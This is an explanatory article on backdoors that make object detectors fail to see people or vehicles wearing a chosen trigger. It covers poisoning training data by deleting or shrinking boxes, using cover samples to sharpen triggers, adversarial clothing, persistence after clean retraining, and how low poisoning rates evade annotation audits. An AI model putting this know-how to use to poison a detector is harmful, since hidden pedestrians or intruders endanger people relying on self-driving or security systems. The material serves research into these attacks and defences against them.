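# Object-disappearance backdoors: how poisoned detectors hide people and vehicles

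## What is an object-disappearance backdoor?

An object-disappearance backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into an object detector, the software that finds and labels people, cars and other things in camera images. The detector works normally until a person or vehicle carrying a chosen object or pattern comes into view, and then it fails to detect that person or vehicle.

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) filmed an example in a small conference room for *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. Three people sit about a metre from the camera, one in grey clothes, one in a red T-shirt with a cartoon bear, and one in a blue T-shirt with the same bear. Three backdoored detectors, all designs from 2018 to 2020, draw a box labelled "person" round the people in grey and red. Two of the detectors draw no box round the person in blue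 in any frame of the clip, and the third draws none in 87% of frames. The blue shirt is an ordinary one that the researchers bought online for about $3.50, and another colour or logo would have worked as well. Both the blue and the bear have to be visible. When the wearer turns round and hides the bear, the box comes back. Papers on hiding people call the effect "cloaking".

### Boxes, scores and overlap

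For each image, a detector returns a list of objects. Each entry gives a class (such as "person" or "car"), the corner coordinates of a rectangle called the bounding box, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software discards boxes that score below it. For example, a box around a person that scores 0.6 is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but discarded at 0.7.

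Training data have the same form as the detector's output, but without the scores. Annotators draw a box round each object in thousands of images and name its class, and anything without a box counts as background. The training procedure then adjusts the detector until its output is close to these annotations.

To decide whether a predicted box matches a real object, researchers compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

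$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high. If one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. The usual cut-off for a match is 0.5.

Most detectors first produce a cluster of overlapping candidate boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If the best candidate for a person drops out, the next best takes its place, so an attack that lowers scores hides the person only if every candidate in the cluster falls below the threshold. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, a backdoor that hijacks NMS itself and can make objects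 disappear, among other effects.

Detectors come in three families. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, FCOS and CenterNet, predict boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. Two-stage detectors, mainly Faster R-CNN, propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region as a type of object or as background. Transformer detectors, such as DETR and DINO, predict a set of objects directly using attention, a mechanism that relates each part of an image to the others. Their training matches each object to a single prediction, so they usually don't need NMS.

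### Triggers and poisoned images

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or object chosen by the attacker. A digital trigger is a pattern that the attacker pastes into the image file. A physical trigger is a real object in front of the camera, like the bear shirt. The distinction matters when judging the threat, because a person walking past a surveillance camera cannot edit its files.

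The attacker installs the backdoor with poisoned training images. For a disappearance backdoor these usually show the trigger and lack the box round the object that is meant to vanish. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered,

$$P=\frac{|D_{\text{modified}}|}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of images in the training set. Ma and colleagues used 502 poisoned images, about 3% of their training data; earlier work on cloaking, by their account, went as high as 20%. A low rate is worth a good deal to an attacker, who then has fewer images to film and annotate and leaves less for an inspector to find.

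### Three ways in

All of this requires influence over the detector before it goes into service. Ma and colleagues describe three openings.

Collecting and annotating images takes a lot of labour, so a company may buy its training data. A dishonest supplier can slip poisoned images into the delivery. Such a supplier is a data-only attacker, who can alter images and annotations but has no access to the training run. Checking the delivery takes a lot of work because a street scene may hold dozens of objects, and one person without a box looks like an annotator's mistake. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the attacker posts a poisoned dataset on the internet for others to use.

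A company may also outsource the training itself, supplying the images and specifying the type of detector. The contractor can then add poisoned images and also change the loss function (the formula that scores the detector's errors during training) or other settings. This training-control attacker is in a stronger position than one who can only poison images. To hide people satisfactorily from the two-stage Faster R-CNN, Ma and colleagues needed to modify the loss function as well as poison the images.

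The company may also download a pretrained detector and adapt it, for instance by training it further to recognise an extra category. The backdoor then has to survive that training. Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that further training on clean images did not remove the backdoors they had built. In 2025, Ma and colleagues still measured an average success rate of 78% against CenterNet in a test of this kind, well below their results when they controlled the data or the training directly.

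### Measuring a disappearance

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects carrying the trigger that the detector misses, or the share of video frames showing such an object in which the detector misses it. Ma and colleagues use frames, and count one as a success when no box overlaps the person wearing the trigger shirt with an IoU of at least 0.5. A badly misplaced box therefore also counts as a disappearance.

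An attack success rate (ASR) reported without a baseline can overstate an attack's effect, because detectors also miss people when there is no attack. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests adversarial clothing against a control, a random camouflage print that was not designed to fool the detector. In digital tests against YOLOv5, the control had an ASR of 12.8%. In a separate comparison by distance, the same kind of print reached 32.2% at nine metres. An ASR of 30% on small, distant figures may therefore reflect the detector's ordinary misses rather than the attack.

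The standard measure of a detector's overall quality is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Each class's average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. A buyer checking a detector would normally measure its mAP on clean test images.

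The number comes out fine. Ma and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of three detectors on VOC 2007, a public test set with 20 classes of object:

| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, backdoored | AP for "person", clean | AP for "person", backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.19 | 86.14 | 89.20 | 88.70 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.15 | 86.29 | 89.75 | 89.86 |
| CenterNet | 76.50 | 76.53 | 81.34 | 82.14 |

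Two of the three backdoored detectors score slightly higher than their clean counterparts, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the additional training. Nobody in the test set wears the blue bear shirt, so the backdoor never activates, and the buyer measures only the normal behaviour that the attacker deliberately preserved. A larger clean test set would not reveal the backdoor either, because it would also lack the shirt.

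Someone who looked only at mAP could miss the backdoor even if the test set were full of triggers. If YOLOv3 detected none of the people in the images, its AP for that class would fall from 89 to zero, but mAP averages over 20 classes and would drop by only about 4.5 points. The AP for that class is also meaningless if the annotations of the triggered test images leave out the people who are supposed to vanish, because there are no boxes of that class left to find. Chan and colleagues therefore scored the triggered images against the original annotations, so that a working backdoor produces a low AP for the hidden class.

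### From wrong labels to missing people

Backdoor attacks on detectors grew out of attacks on image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, as the canonical demonstration. The best-known example from BadNets, as Ma and colleagues recount it, was a stop sign that the model labeled as a speed-limit sign. In 2020 Lin and colleagues made a model label a person holding an umbrella as a traffic light. In both cases the label was wrong, but the output still showed that something was there.

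Two 2022 papers described attacks that make a detector miss an object altogether. *Dangerous Cloaking*, first posted in January 2022, used natural objects as physical triggers. *BadDet* used digital triggers and included disappearance as one of four kinds of detector backdoor. *CIS-BA* (2025) credits work with a T-shirt as the first to show that physical triggers were feasible against detectors, and describes the field as still in its early stages.

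The other kinds of backdoor are easy to tell apart from disappearance by their output. A misclassification backdoor leaves the box where it was and changes the class, either for the object beside the trigger or for everything in the image. A generation backdoor adds a box for an object that isn't there, such as a person on an empty motorway, which could make a self-driving car brake. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes a backdoor that disables the whole detector. Its Sponge variant floods the output with false boxes, and its Blinding variant makes the detector classify every object as background.

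Blinding makes everyone vanish at once, and an operator is more likely to notice a busy street with no boxes than a street with one box missing. Blinding also assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process. The categories can overlap. *DETOUR* (2026) cites AnywhereDoor, a backdoor that can produce either misclassification or disappearance from a single trigger placed anywhere in the image.

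### Adversarial patches and clothing

People can also hide from a detector that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that lowers the scores of the boxes round its wearer. The attacker has to compute it against a model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, published in 2020, set this up as an optimisation over a pattern $\delta$:

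$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_i')\right]+\lambda\, g(\delta)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the $i$-th of $M$ video frames with the pattern laid over the shirt, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random changes in lighting, scale, rotation and how the cloth wrinkles. For the detector YOLOv2, $f$ is the highest score of any "person" box in the frame. The term $g$ penalises jagged patterns, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The optimisation looks for a pattern that keeps the highest "person" score as low as possible, averaged over these changes.

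An attacker who uses a patch designs its pattern to fool a detector without changing the model. This requires no access to training, only a detector to optimise against, preferably the one in use. An attacker who uses a backdoor needs access to training to change the model itself, but can then choose a trigger of any appearance, such as an ordinary shirt.

The early clothing worked about half the time. Xu and colleagues reported in 2020 that their shirt hid its wearer in 57% of physical video frames against YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, and in 47% against Faster R-CNN, from 2015. The digital figures were 74% and 61%. (An early version of the paper claimed up to 79% and 63% against YOLOv2, the numbers given in VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*.) The preprint, *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2019), breaks the physical average for YOLOv2 down into 64% indoors,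 47% outdoors, and 59% in places and on people not in the training videos. The shirt worked well up to an angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of four metres, but much worse at 30 degrees. A print optimised for one of the two detectors hid the wearer from the other in only 10 to 13% of digital tests. These results used a confidence threshold of 0.7, which makes disappearing easier than a threshold of 0.5 would.

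Others did better under narrower conditions. Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, reported 100% success for people standing still and 77% for people moving, also against YOLOv2 and assuming the attacker knows which detector is used. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, noted that success rates could still fall sharply when the camera moved around the wearer, so they covered the whole garment with the pattern instead of just the chest.

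By 2026 much of that weakness had gone. In a paper from August of that year, Wang and colleagues build a camouflage print from small tiles and optimise both the tiles and their arrangement on a rendered human figure, under changing viewpoints, weather and light. They tested it on ten detectors from all three families, from SSD and Faster R-CNN to YOLO26, and report an average ASR of 86.2%. Against YOLOv5 in digital tests, the ASR was 97.5%. A well-known 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues scored 12.6% in the same comparison, no better than the random camouflage. When Wang and colleagues repeated that patch across the whole outfit, its ASR rose to 62.1%, so a large part of the progress seems to come from covering more of the clothing.

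Transfer between detectors has improved too. A print that Wang and colleagues optimised on YOLOv8 hid the figure from FCOS in 97.2% of tests, from YOLOv5 in 75.8% and from YOLO26 in 63.2%, though they single these out as good transfers. Most of their numbers come from rendered figures pasted into street scenes. With real clothes they report more than 90% success at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In the digital tests, the attack success rate fell from 95.9% at three metres to 60.8% at nine. Defences have not kept up with adversarial clothing. *PBCAT* (2025) observes that most of them target patches, the simplest form of physical attack, rather than full-garment patterns.

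This somewhat weakens a common argument for worrying about backdoors in particular. In January 2025, Ma and colleagues stressed that backdoors stay effective in real-world conditions where adversarial patches are less reliable, but the patch studies they cited for this date from 2017 to 2020. The gap in reliability looks much smaller when backdoors are compared with clothing like that from 2026, though none of these papers tests both attacks on the same footage.

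A backdoor still lets the attacker choose the trigger freely. An adversarial print has to be generated by optimisation, and someone has to wear it, normally the person who wants to hide. A backdoor can use clothing that people already wear for their own reasons. Ma and colleagues give the example of a company uniform that triggers a backdoor in a self-driving system, so that the car fails to detect the employees, who have no part in the attack and no way of knowing about it.

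## How does deleting a bounding box teach a detector to hide an object?

An attacker who wants a detector to miss people in a certain T-shirt has to supply training images in which people wearing it have no bounding boxes. The attacker usually adds the shirt, which acts as the trigger, to some of the people in the images and deletes their boxes. Training then counts every detection of those people as a mistake and adjusts the detector until it stops detecting them. People without the trigger keep their boxes, so the detector continues to find them.

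### The poisoning step

Chan and colleagues set this out formally. The annotation $y$ of an image $x$ is a list of objects. Each object $o_i$ in the list has a class $c_i$ and a box, given by the coordinates of two opposite corners. The attacker picks a target class $t$, such as "person", and a share of the training images to alter. In each of those images the attacker lays the trigger over the top-left corner of every box of class $t$:

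$$x_{\text{poisoned}}=\alpha\otimes x_{\text{trigger}}+(1-\alpha)\otimes x$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\alpha$ sets how opaque the trigger is. At 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the photograph still shows through. The attacker then replaces the annotation with

$$y_{\text{target}}=\{\,o_i\in y : c_i\neq t\,\}$$

which keeps the boxes of every other class and drops those of the target class. A photograph of two people, a dog and a bicycle would get two triggers, one on each person, and an annotation that lists only the dog and the bicycle.

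The remaining boxes also affect what the detector learns. If the bicycle's box overlaps one of the triggers, the detector must still find the bicycle, so it learns to miss people near the trigger rather than everything near it. The attacker does nothing more after poisoning the images, and whoever trains the detector runs the normal procedure on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

### Why a region without a box counts as background

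A detector needs examples of background as well as objects, and training takes the background examples from wherever the annotation has no box. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, point out that the standard cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with the annotated answers, assumes that regions are positive if labeled and negative otherwise. A region containing an unlabeled person is therefore treated as background.

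In *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets*, Abbasi, Laurendeau and Gagné (2020) describe how missing boxes affect YOLO's training. The detector divides an image into a grid and places several template boxes, called anchors, at each cell. For each anchor, it predicts coordinates, class probabilities and "objectness", the probability that the anchor contains any object. During training, an anchor that overlaps an annotated box closely enough gets an objectness target of 1, and all the others get 0. If YOLO correctly detects an unlabelled person with an objectness near 1, the target is still 0, so the loss is large.

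The coordinate and class parts of the loss apply only to anchors that match an annotated box. When the attacker deletes a person's box, training no longer corrects the predicted location or class for that person and only pushes the objectness score down.

### The arithmetic for one person

Suppose a one-stage detector gives a person a confidence of $p=0.9$. It computes this number from a raw score $z$, called the logit, with the formula $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. Let $u$ be the training target, 1 if the annotation has a box there and 0 if it doesn't. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient on the logit are

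$$L=-\left[u\ln p+(1-u)\ln(1-p)\right],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p-u$$

| Annotation | Target $u$ | Loss | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box present | 1 | $-\ln 0.9=0.105$ | $0.9-1=-0.1$ |
| Box deleted | 0 | $-\ln 0.1=2.303$ | $0.9-0=+0.9$ |

Training moves the logit in the direction opposite to the gradient. With the box present, the detector is already nearly right, so training raises the logit only slightly. With the box deleted, training pushes the logit down nine times as strongly. This push weakens as the confidence falls. The gradient is +0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and only +0.1 at a confidence of 0.1. The logit has to fall by about 2.2 to bring this person's confidence below a threshold of 0.5.

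Some one-stage detectors use a variant called focal loss, which makes the imbalance far greater. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, review the formula. Without its constant weighting factor it is

$$FL(q)=-(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q$$

where $q$ is the probability that the detector gives to the annotated answer. In the example, $q$ is 0.9 with the box present and 0.1 with it deleted. At $\gamma=2$, a common setting, the two losses are 0.001 and 1.87, and the gradients on the logit are −0.003 and +1.10. The correctly annotated person now contributes almost nothing, while the person without a box counts for more than before. Focal loss concentrates training on hard examples, and a clearly visible person whose annotation reads "background" is about as hard as an example can be. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft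 Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, had already warned that focal loss produces large wrong gradients for objects that annotators have missed.

### Why the detector still finds everyone else

A push of +0.9 on a person's logit changes weights that the detector uses for all people. If the deletions had no other effect, a few hundred of them would make the detector worse at finding people in general, and the buyer would notice.

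A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows why this doesn't happen. Let the logit for a person be

$$z=b+w\,s$$

where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is visible on the person and 0 if it isn't. The number $b$ stands for the detector's general response to people, and $w$, which starts at zero, for its response to the trigger. Take 100 people in the training images, all with a confidence of 0.9. Of these, 97 have boxes and no trigger, and three have the trigger and no box. The gradients add up as follows:

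$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=97\times(-0.1)+3\times 0.9=-7.0$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=3\times 0.9=+2.7$$

Training therefore raises $b$, the response to people in general, and lowers $w$, the response to the trigger, until $w$ is negative and $b+w$ is far below zero. The detector then no longer detects the three people with the trigger, while the other 97 score higher than they did at the start.

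With 20 triggered people in 100, the gradient on $b$ starts at +10, so everybody's score falls at first. But $w$ falls faster, with a gradient of +18, and once $w$ separates the two groups, the 80 people with boxes pull $b$ back up. A real detector has millions of weights and has to learn to recognise the trigger before it can respond to it, so the toy model can't be used to estimate how many images this takes. It does show that the trigger becomes the separating feature because only the trigger is present in every deleted case and absent from the rest. Poses, faces, lighting and backgrounds occur both with and without boxes, so lowering the score for any of them would add to the loss on people whose boxes are still there.

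*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) calls this "shortcut learning", in which training robustly links one uniform pattern to the output the attacker wants. The trigger is easy to learn because it hardly varies, while people vary a great deal in appearance.

The confidence scores that Chan and colleagues measured in 2022 fit this explanation. Without the trigger, boxes of the target class averaged above 0.75. With the trigger, the boxes that vanished averaged below 0.22, and more than 80% of them scored below 0.15. A drop from 0.75 to 0.22 lowers the logit by about 2.4. They say the trigger "offsets" the person's features, which is what a negative $w$ does. They also checked whether the patch was simply covering something the detector needed, and found that clean detectors missed fewer than 5% of the same objects.

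In a crowd, if the attacker puts the trigger on one person and deletes only that person's box, a nearby person's box may contain part of the trigger and remain in the annotation. Training then pushes the score near the trigger down for one person and up for the other. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) avoids this contradiction by poisoning one randomly chosen box, then all the boxes that overlap it, then all those that overlap them, until no overlapping box is left. Shin reported attack success rates of 98.3% on Faster R-CNN, 99.4% on YOLOv3 and 99.9% on YOLOv5. However, that attacker controls the training and optimises a faint digital trigger together with the detector, so the figures don't measure the effect of deletion alone.

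### Why ordinary missing boxes don't have this effect

Annotators often leave out boxes. Wu and colleagues wrote that about 17% of the objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, have no box, and that the annotations in Open Images V4 cover only 43% of objects. Detectors trained on these collections still work, which may seem odd if a missing box teaches a detector to ignore an object.

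Detectors trained on data with missing boxes still work because the omissions are mostly haphazard. If a share $m$ of people in the toy model have no box, and no visible feature distinguishes them from the rest, the average gradient on $b$ is $p-(1-m)$, which is zero when $p=1-m$. If 30% of people lack boxes, everyone's score falls to about 0.7, which is still above a threshold of 0.5, so nobody disappears.

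In 2018 Wu and colleagues randomly deleted 30% of the boxes in each class of the VOC data and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. Its mAP fell from 81.3 to 76.8, and with half the boxes deleted it was still 69.1. The detector's confidence scores dropped, even for objects it found correctly, but mAP depends on the order of the scores, which stayed much the same. On the training images, mAP was 84. Wu and colleagues argue that it would have been below 70 if the detector had learned to treat the unlabelled objects as background.

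Missing boxes harm one-stage detectors more, because every anchor contributes to their training. A two-stage detector trains its region-proposal stage on a small random sample of background anchors, perhaps 128 out of hundreds of thousands, so an unlabelled object is rarely among them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the one-stage RetinaNet in 2020, its mAP fell from 76.8 with all boxes to 71.6 with 21% of them missing and 59.8 with 65% missing. This loss is serious, but it affects detection in general, and an attacker can't trigger it for one person.

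When missing boxes follow a pattern, they can harm one class more than others. In 2020, Abbasi and colleagues merged two sets of images. The first was annotated for only six classes, including "horse". The second was annotated for six different classes, including "person", "car" and "bus", and each image had to contain at least one object from those classes. In the merged set, 48% of the boxes were missing. YOLO's mAP fell from 78.0 to 60.3, but its average precision for horses fell from 82.5 to 18.7, a much bigger drop than for any other class. One possible reason is that people ride horses. A horse in the second set never had a box and would usually have had a rider or a vehicle nearby, so the rider may have acted a little like an accidental trigger.

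A poisoner leaves out boxes in a perfectly regular pattern. The people without boxes in the poisoned images all wear the same shirt, and this gives the images away. The number of missing boxes can stay small compared with ordinary carelessness. *Dangerous Cloaking* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) poisoned 3% of images, while 17% of objects in COCO have no box. The first figure counts images and the second counts objects, but someone who only tallied missing boxes would have little reason to be suspicious.

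### Cover samples

So far the trigger has been a single thing that is either present or absent. A blue shirt with a bear on it has at least two parts, and if all the poisoned images show both, the training data doesn't establish which one matters. The detector might learn to miss anyone in blue, or anyone with a bear on their shirt.

Cover samples teach the detector to tell the trigger from similar things. They are training images that contain something similar to the trigger and have correct annotations. Ma, Li and colleagues filmed three volunteers in blue, black and yellow shirts with the same bear on them, cut the videos into frames, and drew a box round everyone except the person in blue. The people with boxes were often in the same frame as the person without one.

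The toy model can be extended to show what this does. Let

$$z=3+w_1\cdot\text{blue}+w_2\cdot\text{bear}$$

so that someone with neither feature has a confidence of 0.95. With only blue bear shirts in the poisoned images, the gradients on $w_1$ and $w_2$ are identical and the two weights fall together. By the time the wearer's logit has reached −3, a confidence of 0.05, each weight stands at −3. Someone in a yellow bear shirt then has a logit of 0 and a confidence of 0.5, and so does someone in plain blue. Both would flicker in and out of detection.

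If the training data also include people in yellow and black bear shirts, with their boxes, training pushes $w_2$ back towards zero, because the bear alone must no longer lower the score. But $w_1$ then has to provide all the suppression, at about −6, and everyone in blue disappears. To prevent this, the training data also need people in plain blue who have boxes. With both kinds of cover sample, a simple sum of the two effects no longer fits well. With a starting score of 3, the best fit gives a confidence of 0.73 for people with either feature alone and 0.27 for those with both. To do better, the detector has to learn a feature for the combination of blue and a bear, which a deep network can do. Once it does, only people with both features disappear, rather than anyone with a bear or anyone in blue.

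The clean part of the training data, several thousand ordinary photographs, presumably contained plenty of people in blue clothes with correct boxes. These would have served as cover samples without the attacker having to add any. Whatever the reason, the detector distinguished the trigger from similar clothing as Ma, Li and colleagues intended. In their 2022 tests, it still boxed people in red and grey bear shirts, although neither colour had appeared in the poisoned images, and it boxed people in the blue shirt when the bear was out of view.

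*DeepPayload* (2021) uses the same idea in a different kind of backdoor. It attaches a small separate network to a finished model, solely to recognise the trigger. This network's training images included false triggers, which were random pictures blended into ordinary photographs in the same way as the real trigger but labelled "no trigger". Without them, the network might have learned to respond to any pasted-in picture.

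A tight boundary helps an attacker by reducing accidental disappearances that might alert the operator and by making a tester less likely to find the trigger by chance. However, the camera has to capture all the parts of the trigger clearly. Ma, Li and colleagues found that distance and lighting mattered most to the attack, because they affect how clearly the logo appears in the video.

### How well deletion worked in 2022

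Chan and colleagues tested deletion with "person" as the target class and a digital trigger, a chessboard pattern of 29 by 29 pixels. They poisoned 20% of the images and trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 detectors on each of two public datasets, COCO (80 classes) and a combination of VOC 2007 and 2012. The attack works if average precision on the triggered images is low when scored against the original annotations.

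| Detector and dataset | AP for "person", clean images | AP for "person", triggered images | mAP, clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.6 | 27.1 | 76.7 | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8 | 11.2 | 36.9 | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 76.8 | 51.0 | 78.2 | 55.3% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3 | 32.1 | 53.9 | 57.4% |

The trigger lowered the detectors' average precision for people by 26 to 50 points, but even in the best case the attack failed on one person in five, and against YOLOv3 it failed on more than two in five. In the same paper, a smaller trigger that makes the detector report a person who isn't there succeeded more than 95% of the time with half as many poisoned images. According to Chan and colleagues, hiding a person is harder because the detector has to learn that the trigger cancels a person's features, which are strong and varied, whereas to create a false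 person it only has to recognise the trigger.

Changing the trigger's position or pattern made little difference. Moving it from the corner to a random place inside the box gave an ASR of 67.8% for Faster R-CNN on VOC, practically the same as before. Pictures of a watermelon, the sun or a Pokéball worked about as well as the chessboard. A larger trigger and a higher poisoning rate each made the attack more effective.

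The choice of class mattered more. With "sheep" as the target instead of "person", average precision on triggered images fell only from 81.9 to 58.2, and the ASR was 37.2%. Chan and colleagues conclude that the attack needs many examples of the class it is meant to hide. But the poisoning rate was 1% for sheep and 20% for people, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the class and how much from the smaller number of poisoned images.

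These results have not held for all detectors. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried plain deletion on COCO. It worked on the transformer detector DINO but mostly failed on FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

### Zero-size boxes and objects of any class

Instead of deleting the box, the attacker can shrink it to nothing. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, describe each box by its centre $(\hat{x},\hat{y})$, width $w$, height $h$ and class $c$, and change the annotation of a triggered object as follows:

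$$[\hat{x},\hat{y},w,h,c]\;\rightarrow\;[\hat{x},\hat{y},0,0,c]$$

The box's entry stays in the file, but the box has no area, so its intersection and IoU with any predicted box are zero. A detector that assigns targets by overlap therefore treats the object's region as background, just as it does when the box is deleted.

The more important change is that Luo and colleagues put the trigger on objects selected at random from all classes, so the detector learns not to detect anything with the patch, whether it is a person, a stop sign or a bear. They call such an attack untargeted, but *DETOUR* defines an untargeted disappearance attack as one that removes every object in the image.

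Luo and colleagues tested three detectors on COCO in 2022. They poisoned 5% of the training samples, and their trigger was a white patch in the middle of the object, covering 1% of its bounding box. The scores below are average precision at an IoU of 0.5 over all classes, on test images in which every object has the patch.

| Detector | Clean detector, patched images | Backdoored detector, patched images | Backdoored detector, clean images |
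|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 20.1 | 57.5 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 53.1 | 14.1 | 56.9 |
| TOOD | 55.4 | 22.0 | 57.8 |

The patch alone lowers a clean detector's score by only about three to five points, so covering the objects doesn't explain why they disappear. Four patch designs gave nearly the same results on Faster R-CNN. Raising the poisoning rate strengthened the attack but lowered accuracy on clean images. Luo and colleagues printed the patch, stuck it on a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and photographed them with an iPhone. The backdoored Sparse R-CNN missed both objects, though these are examples and not a measured success rate.

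Average precision is an imprecise measure of how many objects an attack hides, because it also falls when a detector draws extra or misplaced boxes. Dunnett and colleagues found both kinds of error in their 2026 tests of this attack and suspected that the zero-size boxes caused them. An object-by-object count showed that the attack hid far fewer objects from FCOS and Faster R-CNN than the drop in average precision suggests. Other researchers have also used zero-size boxes. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), a study of defences, models a disappearance attack by placing one at the object's centre.

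### What happens after further training on clean images

In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives further training by poisoning detectors on COCO and then training them on clean VOC images. The trigger still reduced average precision for people from 85.9 to 34.4 on Faster R-CNN and from 86.8 to 52.1 on YOLOv3. The attack success rate was 80.0% for Faster R-CNN and 57.4% for YOLOv3 on COCO before the clean training, and fell to 63.0% and 50.9% afterwards. Some of that decline may come from the change of test images, since detectors poisoned directly on VOC reached only 67.3% and 55.3%.

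The toy model suggests why the backdoor lasts. The gradient on $w$ is a sum over people with the trigger, and clean images contain none, so the gradient is zero and clean training leaves $w$ unchanged. In a real detector, the response to the trigger shares weights with everything else and can drift, but no clean example corrects it directly. Backdoors that change an object's class did much worse in the same test, with success rates between 14% and 18%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets defining classes differently. In VOC, "tv" covers laptops and computer monitors, while in COCO it means televisions. A backdoor that hides people depends only on the features of people, which are much the same in both datasets.

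Luo and colleagues got a similar result with zero-size boxes. They trained their backdoored Faster R-CNN further on 10% of the clean test images, at the original learning rate. Its mAP on patched images remained below 15, compared with 35.2 for a detector without the backdoor. They also tried pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean images in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, but mAP on patched images fell as they removed more neurons.

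## Can hiding be taught without leaving boxes missing?

Deleting boxes leaves evidence, because anyone who opens a poisoned image can see a person with no box. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues write in *ShrinkBox* (2025) that a quick scan of the dataset would expose the attack. Parsons and Li argue in *Mirage* (2026) that companies review the annotations they buy precisely to catch this kind of error. But Ma and colleagues (2025) thought an inspector would mistake a missing box for an annotator's error.

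Researchers have found at least three ways to poison a detector without leaving a visible object unboxed. All three work to some extent, but each lacks an advantage of deleting boxes.

### How likely is an audit to notice?

Whether an inspector notices the missing boxes depends mostly on how many images the attacker poisons and how many the inspector opens, but also on how many boxes were already missing. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 500 or 600 images from each of four standard datasets and counted the visible objects without a box. The share was 11.1% in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in VOC and 41.5% in the driving dataset KITTI, where the count included areas that the original annotators had deliberately skipped.

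Most of these objects are small, half hidden or tightly packed, unlike a person in a trigger shirt a few metres from the camera, so large, unmistakable objects are a fairer comparison. Penquitt and colleagues found 761 of these without boxes in 11,540 VOC images, or about seven per hundred images. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attacker adds another three per hundred. An inspector would find accidental omissions about twice as often as poisoned images, and could tell them apart only by the shirt.

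Inspectors also overlook things, especially rare ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same weakness. These tasks are only analogous to checking annotations, since a person without a box in a quiet room is probably easier to spot than a weapon in a suitcase, while one in a crowded street may be harder. But even when Penquitt and colleagues had workers re-annotate images, making three passes over each to add missing objects, between 4% and 12% of objects still had no box.

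Suppose, then, that an inspector notices 70% of the poisoned images they open. If they check $n$ images at random and the poisoning rate is $P$, the chance of noticing at least one is

$$1-(1-0.7P)^n$$

One missing box proves little, but two people in the same shirt who both lack boxes might make the inspector suspicious. The chance of noticing two missing boxes therefore matters more than the chance of noticing one.

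| Poisoning rate | Images checked | Notices at least one | Notices at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 88% | 62% |
| 3% | 200 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.14% | 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.14% | 1,000 | 62% | 26% |

At the 20% poisoning rate that Chan and colleagues used in 2022, someone who opened twenty images would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one poisoned image. So a quick scan would probably catch the older attacks, if somebody does it and pays attention to clothing. It would probably miss an attack that poisoned only 20 of 14,000 images (0.14%).

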